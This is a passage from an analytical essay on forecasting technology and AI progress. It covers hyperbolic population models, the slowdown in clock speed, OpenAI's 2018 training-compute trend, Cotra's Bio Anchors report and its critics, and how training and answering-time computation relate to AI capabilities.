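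To settle the matter, researchers could randomly assign a few hundred questions with usable data to experts or to a curve, but none of these studies did that. The next best evidence comes from comparisons of both methods on the same questions, such as Meng and colleagues' study of energy costs and the 2022 tournament. The forecasters did not clearly beat a trend rule in either one, which supports starting from a trend when a good data series exists. These comparisons provide no evidence about questions without such a series, including most of the social changes that Kurzweil tried to predict.

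A similar doubt applies to the high scores for computing, which Albright attributes to steady trends. The computing forecasts may also have been easier to satisfy. The forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" sets no threshold for "pervasive", while a forecast that people will hibernate for months can be clearly judged true or false. Albright's explanation would be more convincing if computation had in fact grown more steadily than other technologies improved.

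## Is the growth of computation steadier than other trends?

Albright attributed the good forecasts about computing to its sustained trends. Other quantities have also followed smooth curves for decades and then departed from them, and world population followed one of the smoothest. A long smooth record therefore does not by itself show that computing is different.

### A population curve that ended in infinity

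In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a formula to 24 estimates of the world's population since the time of Christ. With *t* for the year, and with the constants that *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) restates, the formula is:

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

If the exponent is rounded to 1, the population is 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. That gives 179 million with 1,000 years left, 1.79 billion with 100, 17.9 billion with ten, and an infinite population when no time is left. The exact date, 2026.87, corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke.

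In this formula the percentage growth rate rises with the population, whereas in exponential growth it stays the same. Von Foerster and his co-authors reasoned that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population develops better technology, which lets it grow faster. The yearly growth rate is roughly 1 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5 percent in 1960, 3 percent in 1993 and 10 percent in 2017.

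The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent, and the standard error of the doomsday date was only five and a half years. The three calculated that Napoleon could have predicted that date to within 30 years from the figures of his time. But these margins assume that the formula continues to hold. Using newer data, Yakovenko finds that it describes only the period from about 1700 to 2000, which he attributes to industry and fossil fuels. He finds that population followed a much slower curve before 1700.

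The date when the formula failed depends on whether one checks the growth rate or the population. The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), so the mechanism stopped working within a few years of publication. But the population was already ahead of the curve in 1960, at about 3 billion people against the curve's 2.8 billion, and it stayed ahead for decades. In 1987 Umpleby published a paper titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the population fell behind the curve only around 1993, and the formula had been closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. A forecaster who checked only the population would have kept trusting the formula for about thirty years after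 the growth rate peaked.

The formula gave about 54 billion people for mid-2023, when the actual figure was 8.06 billion. The population on 13 November 2026 was about 8.33 billion, an estimate that extends the UN's 1 July projection of 8.30 billion (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2026) at this year's growth rate of 0.83 percent. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower July figure of 8.2 billion.

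Von Foerster and his co-authors projected what would happen to the population if growth continued as before. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) points out that they did not think the population could become infinite. They argued for cutting the birth rate by about half, and it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The trend in births ended through the decisions of hundreds of millions of families, and no one could have predicted the timing of those decisions from the previous nineteen centuries of population figures.

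Yakovenko replaces the old formula with one that peaks in 2030 at 8.23 billion people. The UN projection for July 2026 is already higher, although he fitted his formula to World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's. The UN (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its demographers project births and deaths separately, so they can account for a fall in either before it shows in the total.

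### Why the surviving trends look so reliable

The trend in aircraft speed also ended. The official air speed record rose from 41 kilometres an hour in 1906 to 3,530 in 1976, doubling about every 11 years. The 1976 record still stands. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about 85,000 kilometres an hour by 2026, roughly twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. Faster aircraft were possible, but heat and fuel made them expensive and few customers wanted them.

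A 1967 forecast for the European Economic Community, then six countries, predicted that installed power would grow from 3,700 megawatts to 370,000 by 2000, or 15 percent a year for 33 years. It can only have meant nuclear power, because the six countries already used far more electricity than 3,700 megawatts could supply. They had roughly 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, so the forecast was about four times too high.

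Few people now quote either trend, while Moore's law is widely known. This reflects survivorship bias, because trends become famous by lasting, and the famous ones make trends in general look more durable than they are. Suppose 100 quantities are growing steadily, and each has a 5 percent chance of a trend break every year. After 40 years, about 13 will still be growing steadily. Someone who studies only those 13 will find no breaks, yet each still has a 5 percent chance of breaking the following year.

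If some trends are sturdier than others, long survival is evidence that a trend is sturdy. Suppose half of the 100 trends have a 10 percent chance of breaking each year and the other half have a 1 percent chance. After 40 years, nearly all of the fragile trends will have broken and about two-thirds of the sturdy ones will remain, so 98 percent of the survivors will be sturdy. How strongly the long life of Moore's law suggests that it is sturdy therefore depends on how much trends differ, which nobody has measured well.

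One way to avoid survivorship bias is to look at forecasts made before anyone knew which trends would last, such as Moore's of 1965 and 1975 and Moravec's hardware forecasts of 1988. But the bias also arises within computing, because people switch to another measure when the one they have been quoting stops growing.

### Transistors kept doubling while clock speed stopped

Few industrial series have stayed as close to one growth rate for 55 years as the number of transistors on a chip. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Its Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. The count doubled every 2.05 years on average from 1971 to 2000, and every 2.02 years from 2000 to 2022. Nvidia's newer Rubin, with 336 billion, is slightly ahead of that pace.

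Part of the increase came from larger chips. The 4004 covered about 12 square millimetres and the H100 covers 814. Transistor density, a better measure of progress in manufacturing, doubled only every 2.7 years from the 4004 to the H100. Rubin also puts two large pieces of silicon in one package, which raises the count without making any transistor smaller.

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also made chips faster. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had explained why in 1974. The power that a transistor uses is roughly proportional to *C* × *V*² × *f*, where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of its old value, so that each transistor takes up half the area:

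- If the voltage also falls to 0.7, capacitance falls to 0.7 and clock speed can rise by a factor of 1.4. Power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half. Half the power on half the area means that the chip gets no hotter.
- If the voltage stays where it was, power per transistor is 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about the same as before. With twice as many transistors on each square millimetre, the chip produces twice as much heat.

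Engineers call the first case Dennard scaling. It ended because transistors leak current when the voltage is too low, even when switched off, and by the mid-2000s the leakage was too large to ignore. Manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage much, so they stopped raising the clock speed.

Clock speed rose from 740,000 cycles a second in the 4004 to 3.8 billion in the fastest Pentium 4 of 2004, about 30 percent a year for 33 years. At that rate, desktop processors would have reached about 670 billion by 2024, but the fastest ran at about 6 billion. A forecaster who extrapolated this trend in 2004 would have been wrong by a factor of more than 100, despite having a longer record than Farmer and Lafond had for most of their technologies.

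Kurzweil published his forecasts for 2009 and 2019 only a few years before this break. Chip makers responded by putting several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that can be divided. If a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, adding processors can never make the job more than ten times faster. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications that can run side by side, so AI developers could use the extra processors, and the computation available to them kept growing even as growth slowed sharply for many other programs.

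### Price-performance moves in steps

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, asked whether a slowdown in computing could explain why productivity had grown slowly since the mid-2000s. After accounting for new kinds of chip and cloud computing, they found that the cost of computation had kept falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. The end of Dennard scaling was therefore not immediately visible in their measure of the price of computation.

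Estimates of how fast AI chips' performance per dollar grows differ by period and method. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a rate well below the 49 percent that Epoch AI now reports for 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI also found that the performance of large AI computers doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months, which implies that their performance per dollar grew by about a third each year, close to the lower estimate for chips. Over ten years, growth of 30 percent a year multiplies the computation a dollar buys by 14, and growth of 49 percent multiplies it by 54.

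Comparisons over longer periods support the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers about 200 times the performance, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective. Over the nine years between the two chips, that is also growth of about 49 percent a year. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation, so switching to shorter numbers does not by itself raise a chip's score. It still relies on manufacturers' advertised peak speeds, and real programs often run much slower.

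Growth in performance per dollar comes almost entirely from new generations of chip. The H100's performance per dollar rose only about a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025, and that gain came from a lower price, since the design stayed the same. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more than those bought in 2024.

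A forecast based on only part of this cycle can be badly wrong. Over ten years, the 6 percent yearly growth of the period to mid-2024 would give a 1.8-fold improvement, while the yearly doubling that followed would give about 1,000-fold. The average over both periods is a better guide than either rate alone, but three years is too short a period to establish an average for the next decade.

### OpenAI's 2018 trend

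Training compute has grown much faster than any of these series, and one early measurement of it led to a very large forecasting error. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. It increased 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself millions of times.

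AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6×10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 65 months after AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017, which is enough time for 19 doublings at OpenAI's rate. At that rate, the largest training run would have used about 9×10²⁸ FLOP. The usual estimate for GPT-4, one of the largest models of its time, is 2×10²⁵, so the extrapolation was about 4,500 times too high. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million or so to train. At the same cost per FLOP, a run on the trend line would have cost more than $200 billion.

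Growth fell behind the trend almost as soon as OpenAI published it. The forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the computation used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Much of the error came from the last point on the graph, AlphaGo Zero, which used far more computation than almost any other system of its time. With only five years of data, one high point at the end makes the whole line too steep.

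The trend looks steadier over a longer period. From AlexNet to GPT-4, training compute grew about 38-million-fold in ten and a half years, doubling every five months. Epoch AI reports a similar doubling time of 5.2 months for language models since 2020. The growth OpenAI measured was real and very fast, but the period it chose ended on a peak, AlphaGo Zero. A forecast starting from that peak would have been too high even with a better growth rate. Doubling every six months from AlphaGo Zero gives about 3×10²⁶ FLOP by March 2023, some 15 times the estimate for GPT-4.

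OpenAI wrote that, as long as the trend continued, it was "worth preparing for the implications of systems far outside today's capabilities". That advice has held up much better than the growth rate it reported.

### The argument from cost

Two months after OpenAI published its analysis, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing at this pace would quickly become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated the cost of continuing the trend and compared it with the economic output of the United States. They found that the trend would become unsustainable before the end of the decade, whether the computation a dollar buys doubled every four years or, at best, every two.

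When computation grows this fast, cheaper chips do little to slow the growth in spending. If computation grows 11.5-fold a year, spending has to grow 9.7-fold a year when price-performance doubles every four years, and 8.1-fold when it doubles every two. A budget of $10 million would reach $10 trillion in a little over six years in the first case, and in about six and a half in the second.

Lohn and Musser's own numbers already showed slower growth. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computation as the image classifier of 2012, only twice the increase that OpenAI had reported by 2017. They were right that computation could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. But CSET, which published their report, also expected that progress would require developers to shift partly from ever more computation to other approaches. Developers did not make that shift, and Epoch AI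 reports that the trend in computation among the largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

The cost argument thus ruled out one growth rate but did not show which rate was possible. Fivefold annual growth must also reach a budget limit eventually, because its costs grow 3.5-fold a year, but it reaches that limit years later. Most people in 2022, including the superforecasters in that year's tournament, did not expect technology companies to spend as much on AI as they have since.

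### Where training compute stands now

Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Sixteen more months of fivefold yearly growth would put the largest run near 4×10²⁷ FLOP, about eight times as large. Nobody outside the companies can say whether such a run has taken place, because the leading developers do not disclose how much computation they use for training, and there are few or no public estimates for the closed models of 2026.

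The most recent well-studied case went against the trend. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less computation than GPT-4.5, released that February. This was probably because, at the time, training a smaller model further in step-by-step reasoning improved results more cheaply than using a larger model. Developers also spend heavily on experiments and on running their models. Final training runs account for a minority of their research spending on computation, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The computation used in one training run is therefore a weaker indicator than it used to be of how much computation a company puts into AI.

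Chip sales are easier to track because they appear in company accounts. In January, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with an interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In late October, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Only the January figure includes the surge that followed ChatGPT. Epoch sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in its sales by the end of July. Shipments of Google's chips, meanwhile, are accelerating. Google's partner Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

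Even this series may not measure what matters to users. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power on eight-bit numbers grew 2.6-fold. An agent's speed depends heavily on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, which a count of arithmetic operations doesn't include.

### Chips, power and money

Training compute cannot grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the supply grows 2.5-fold, the share of the world's AI chips needed for that run doubles every year, assuming runs get no longer. If the share starts at a tenth, it reaches 100% in a little over three years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes a similar point about companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's total because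 they have taken a larger share of it, and once that share is large, their growth will depend on total production. Epoch adds that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes.

Money for more computation is getting harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building. If training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a $1 billion run would reach $150 billion in four years. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the trends it tracks to continue through 2030. Investors could pay for that if AI revenue keeps growing quickly, so the forecast for computation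 depends partly on a forecast about customers.

Electricity sets a slower limit on the growth of computation. In January the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July Epoch AI put the figure in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to what New York state consumes. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so satellite photographs, permits and power contracts can show much of the capacity that will exist in two years.

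Those plans already allow a small check on one trend. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now known, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. At that rate, the record would reach the equivalent of about 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by then, which would leave the record below its trend, though another company may build something larger.

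### How steady, and compared with what

| Series | Period | Average growth | Departures from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2026 | 41% a year | None lasting |
| Clock speed | 1971–2004 | 30% a year | Rose only about 1.6-fold in the next 20 years |
| Price-performance, Nvidia AI chips | 2016–2025 | 49% a year | Moves in steps with each generation |
| Training compute, largest models | 2012–2023 | 5.3-fold a year | Almost flat from 2018 to early 2021 |
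| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2023–2026 | 6-fold, then 2.5-fold a year | Slowed after 2023 |

Transistor count has arguably grown the most steadily, and manufacturers had a shared roadmap to keep that growth steady. But it is also the measure least directly related to what AI developers can do with a given budget. Training compute is more closely related, but its record goes back only to 2012. With so short a record, Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that error in the estimated growth rate matters as much as future shocks in forecasts about 14 years ahead.

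Computing stands out from other technologies more for its speed than its steadiness. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster tend to have larger yearly shocks. Based on the average relationship they found, a ten-year forecast for a technology that improves 49 percent a year, as AI chips have, would typically be off by a factor of about 2.7, even if the forecaster knew the growth rate exactly. For a technology that improves as slowly as solar modules, the forecast would be off by a factor of about 1.35. But the fast technology would also be expected to improve 54-fold over the decade, and the slow one only 2.7-fold. A typical error would therefore leave the direction and rough scale of the fast technology's forecast intact, but could erase a good part of the progress forecast for the slow one.

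This supports a limited version of Albright's explanation. A forecast that computers will become "much cheaper" or "pervasive" can be correct despite a threefold or even tenfold error, and most of the computing forecasts on the 1967 list were of that kind. An error that large would invalidate Kurzweil's forecast of 20 quadrillion calculations a second, or a forecast that dates an AI capability from the year when training compute passes a given number of operations.

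## Does computation predict what AI systems can do?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the growth of computation to forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated how many operations it would take to train such a model and when a developer could afford them. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she explained that she used the year training becomes affordable as a stand-in for the year transformative AI arrives, though it could arrive earlier or later. Researchers have since measured most of the growth rates she had to guess, so her report is a good test of the method.

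### How the biological anchors report works

The forecast has three steps:

1. Estimate the requirement, which is the number of operations it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
2. Project the yearly growth of spending on a training run, of price-performance, and of algorithmic progress. Multiplying the three gives the growth of effective compute.
3. Find the year when the largest affordable run reaches the requirement.

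Nobody knew how much computation was required, so Cotra took several estimates from biology and gave each a weight. The largest was the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, more than 10⁴⁰ operations, nearly all of it in nematode worms. The middle estimates were for a network about as powerful as a human brain, and differed in how long the network has to work before it learns whether it did well.

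The length of a lesson greatly affects how much computation training takes. Suppose a brain-sized network uses 10¹⁶ operations for each second of activity and needs 10¹⁴ lessons. If a lesson takes one second, training takes 10³⁰ operations. If a lesson takes a day, which is about 10⁵ seconds, training takes 10³⁵, or about 10¹² times as many as GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, which took about 10²³.

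Cotra moved her median date from around 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022). She gave a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. She attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion, not to events in the world.

### The growth rate she got wrong

By February 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, even 2040 looked late to many forecasters. Alexander compared Cotra's growth rates with later estimates from Epoch AI. He judged that she had been close on spending and hardware prices, and so had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. But she had expected algorithmic progress of about 30 percent a year, while the later estimate was about 200 percent, which means tripling each year.

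By Alexander's figures, effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra had expected. Starting from 2020, growth of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years (12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6)) at Cotra's rate, ending in 2042, and about 12 years at Alexander's, ending in 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly in later decades.

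Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was the study of image classifiers that some of the 2022 tournament's forecasters also used, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, for two reasons. Researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, but they could not measure progress towards a model nobody had built. A transformative model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

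Halving every 16 months means growth of 68 percent a year. If she had kept that rate instead of adjusting it, effective compute would have grown about 4.7-fold a year, and twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years. Her adjustment accounts for between three and four years of the ten-year error. About five more come from the difference between 68 percent and the later estimate of 200 percent, and the rest from smaller errors in the other growth rates. Alexander attributes the five years to the choice of image classification, a simple task on which researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, whereas the leading models still had much more room to improve.

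### Checking the report card

Alexander took Epoch's figures from *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox's 2025 report card on a different model, which Tom Davidson published at Open Philanthropy in 2023. Davidson's model treats effective compute as Cotra did, but adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. With Davidson's settings, AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040.

Crox gives different growth rates from Alexander's. He puts the growth of effective compute at about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's original model and about 12-fold in Epoch's data. Twelve orders of magnitude would take 30 years at the first rate and 11 at the second, so the error is even larger than Alexander suggests.

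The gap between 2.5 and 12 also has more than one cause. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress explains a little more than half of it, and physical computation explains the rest. Davidson's settings imply that spending on the largest training runs would grow about 1.9-fold a year and that hardware would improve very slowly. Crox, using Epoch's data, has spending growing 2.5-fold and hardware improving by 35 to 60 percent. Alexander may be right that Cotra's forecasts of spending and prices were close, but Davidson's were not.

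Faster growth alone moved Davidson's date only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also cut the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2×10³². He started from the AI systems of late 2024, which he judged could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. He then counted upwards using Davidson's assumption that going from 1 percent to 100 percent would take six orders of magnitude of effective compute. The 2.5 percent is a rough judgement, and Crox considers anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible. Alexander leaves out the lower requirement when he says that Epoch's numbers bring the model's date to 2030, which makes the growth rates look more decisive than they were.

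Nobody can yet check any of these dates. Alexander credits the corrected model because its date of 2030 matches what well-informed people now expect, but those people read the same Epoch data, so their agreement is weak evidence. The AI Futures Project similarly claims in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that forecasts anchored on the brain have a surprisingly good record. It points out that around 2000 both Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s, but these forecasts will count as a good record only if such AI arrives by then.

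### The critics and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, rejected the whole method. He did not think the brain's computation showed how much a machine of a different design would need. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but many people could by 1920. He argued that because researchers would be looking hard for such an approach, AI would probably come before 2050 even if existing methods would take that long.

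His last argument holds whether or not a new approach appears. Suppose existing methods have a 50 percent chance of producing transformative AI by 2050, and a new approach has an independent 30 percent chance. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65 percent, so the median must be earlier than 2050. Alexander accepts this reasoning but says no new approach has appeared so far, and progress has mostly followed the growth of effective compute, as Cotra assumed.

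Critics of Alexander's review replied in 2026 that the new approach had arrived in 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, although earlier generations each used about 100 times as much as the last. Alexander treats the change as a kink in the trend, too small to count as the revolution Yudkowsky meant. Some of Cotra's defenders add that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far reasoning can replace training. The two sides disagree partly about what would count as a new approach, and Yudkowsky did not define it precisely enough to settle this.

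The critics also object to the use of nematodes. Alexander answers that the extreme estimates hardly matter, because the high and low ones cancel out. The forecast barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible estimate, which assumes a brain-sized network that works for hours or days at a time. The critics reply that including a meaningless estimate shows that the author's method is unreliable, and that the same method produced the plausible estimate. Rough guesses do combine well when each is nearly right. The product of five numbers, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, will typically be wrong by a factor of about five. But if one of the numbers has no connection with the truth, the product could be wrong by any amount.

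David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the review, found a more specific weakness, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the machine learning of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but the model adds algorithmic progress from 2020 onwards, so its result depends on which year's methods the estimate describes. If progress is threefold a year, a five-year mistake would change the computation required by a factor of more than 200.

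The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody will be able to afford any amount of it, however absurd. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the report was still useful because it turned this one into a date. Nostalgebraist had also complained, almost in passing, that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress came from a single paper about image classifiers, and this turned out to be the more important criticism.

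Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, objected that Cotra used single values for growth rates she should have treated as uncertain. By Alexander's account, her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. If she had allowed effective compute to grow between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year, a fixed requirement twelve orders of magnitude above the starting level would have given dates from 2032 to 2042.

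Some readers suspect that social pressure determined Cotra's forecast, and that she would have adjusted another number if faster algorithmic progress had produced a startling date. Alexander doubts this because the image study was almost the only evidence she had on algorithmic progress. His critics point out that when she revised her forecast in 2022, she found several other changes that brought the date forward. This shows that the model could have produced an earlier date, but not that she chose 2050 because it seemed respectable.

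### How fast do methods improve?

Six years later, researchers still disagree about the rate that Cotra got wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates that are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

The rate also depends on the size of the model. The 2024 study implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient over a decade, or 2.7-fold a year. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the main inventions save more computation in larger models. It estimates that the gain for a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations could be as small as 20-fold over a decade, or 35 percent a year. Cotra's 30 percent would therefore have been reasonable for very small models.

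The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at each rate, both if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and if it stops growing.

| Algorithmic progress | With fivefold growth in training compute | With no growth in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold a year (very small models) | 14 years | 92 years |
| 2-fold a year | 12 years | 40 years |
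| 3-fold a year | 10 years | 25 years |
| 6-fold a year | 8 years | 15 years |

As long as training compute grows quickly, the disagreement moves the date by only a few years. If money or chips run short, the date depends almost entirely on algorithmic progress, which researchers know least well. The second column also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without larger training runs, which is doubtful if the largest gains appear only in larger models.

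In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating through AI's own research, with no additional chips or human researchers. It did in 49 percent of his simulations. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the answer, more than learning all the other inputs together. He finds that existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

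The way researchers measure algorithmic progress also makes effective compute look like a better predictor than it is. They compare an older model with a newer one that performs equally well, and attribute the computation saved to better methods. Crox notes that Epoch could not separate better methods from better training data. Any unexplained improvement can end up in the estimate. Alexander's observation that progress since 2020 fits effective compute is therefore partly true by construction. A real test of effective compute requires stating the rate of algorithmic progress in advance, as Cotra did, and then checking whether capabilities improve as predicted.

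### From loss to test scores

A forecaster who knew effective compute exactly would still have to predict what a model could do with it, because scaling laws predict only the model's loss, which is its average error in guessing the next token.

Epoch AI tried to connect the two with its Direct Approach. As *Now THIS is forecasting* explains, this method assumes that a model is as competent as a person at a task if nobody can tell its output from a person's. A model's excess loss, the amount above the lowest possible loss, measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge. For Chinchilla, the excess was about 0.16. A judge who starts undecided and wants odds of ten to one that a machine wrote the text needs total evidence of ln 10, or about 2.3, which takes about 14 tokens. To pass as human for 10,000 tokens, a model would need an excess about 700 times smaller.

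The forecast depends heavily on how much less perceptive human judges are than a perfect one. If a person needs ten times as much text as a perfect judge to tell the model's writing from a human's, the model can have ten times as much excess loss. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, this reduces the training compute required by between five and six orders of magnitude. Epoch's dates are also sensitive to how long the model must pass as human. The Direct Approach replaces Cotra's guess about the brain with measured losses, but it needs new guesses that affect the forecast nearly as much.

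Scores on tests are difficult to forecast for a different reason. Ho and colleagues model the score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, as an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the score rises with capability. If *a* is 1, a model four units below the benchmark's difficulty scores 1.8 percent, and a model three units below scores 4.7 percent. On a test of 100 questions, that is about three more correct answers, which could easily be luck. The same one-unit improvement starting from *C* = *D* raises the score from 50 to 73 percent. A forecaster who sees only the flat beginning of the curve cannot tell whether models will master the benchmark soon or take years to do so. Near the top, the curve flattens again and the benchmark stops measuring progress.

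Ho and colleagues dealt with this by combining benchmarks. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so that easy tests distinguish weak models and hard tests distinguish strong ones. The capability of the best models rose steadily by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). This regularity is encouraging because their method doesn't use dates or computation.

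But the combined scale hides differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models did better on the programming test SWE-bench Verified than their general capability implied, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The researchers also suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had scored well on them. If so, a forecaster who relied on those estimates would predict that models will master those benchmarks later than they actually will.

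### Computation at answering time

Cotra's method assumes that only the computation spent on training matters. When she wrote, chatbots answered without first writing out any reasoning, and the computation behind an answer depended mainly on the size of the model. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer, which takes about 100 times as much computation as the answer alone, and training computation does not include this.

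The effect is clear on Ho and colleagues' scale. GPT-4.5, a very large model that does not reason at length, scored 2.09. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting scored 2.65, an improvement equal to a year of the trend, although OpenAI probably trained it with less computation than GPT-4.5. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scored 2.16. The improvement comes partly from training the models to reason and partly from letting them reason for longer, so these scores do not isolate the effect of extra computation at answering time.

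A forecast therefore has to state how much a user will spend on each answer. A model that can solve a problem for $1,000 has a different economic value from one that can solve it for $1, even if both receive the same score. Tom Cunningham of METR surveyed ways to compare AI agents as their performance changes with spending, in a July 2026 piece listed in METR's *Notes*.

Extra computation at answering time also has limits. Tadepalli argues that running many copies of a weak model cannot always replace a better one, just as no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of a leading AI researcher. In his model, efficiency determines how much work the available chips can do, and capability determines which tasks AI can do. A fast rise in either eventually stops helping if the other does not keep up. A single total of operations, whether spent on training or on answers,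 cannot measure both efficiency and capability.

### Extrapolating what AI systems can do

Forecasters can avoid estimating how much computation a task needs by extrapolating a measure of capability directly. The AI Futures Project gives this reason for basing its model on METR's task horizons instead of estimates of the brain's computation. Cotra had no comparable series to extrapolate in 2020.

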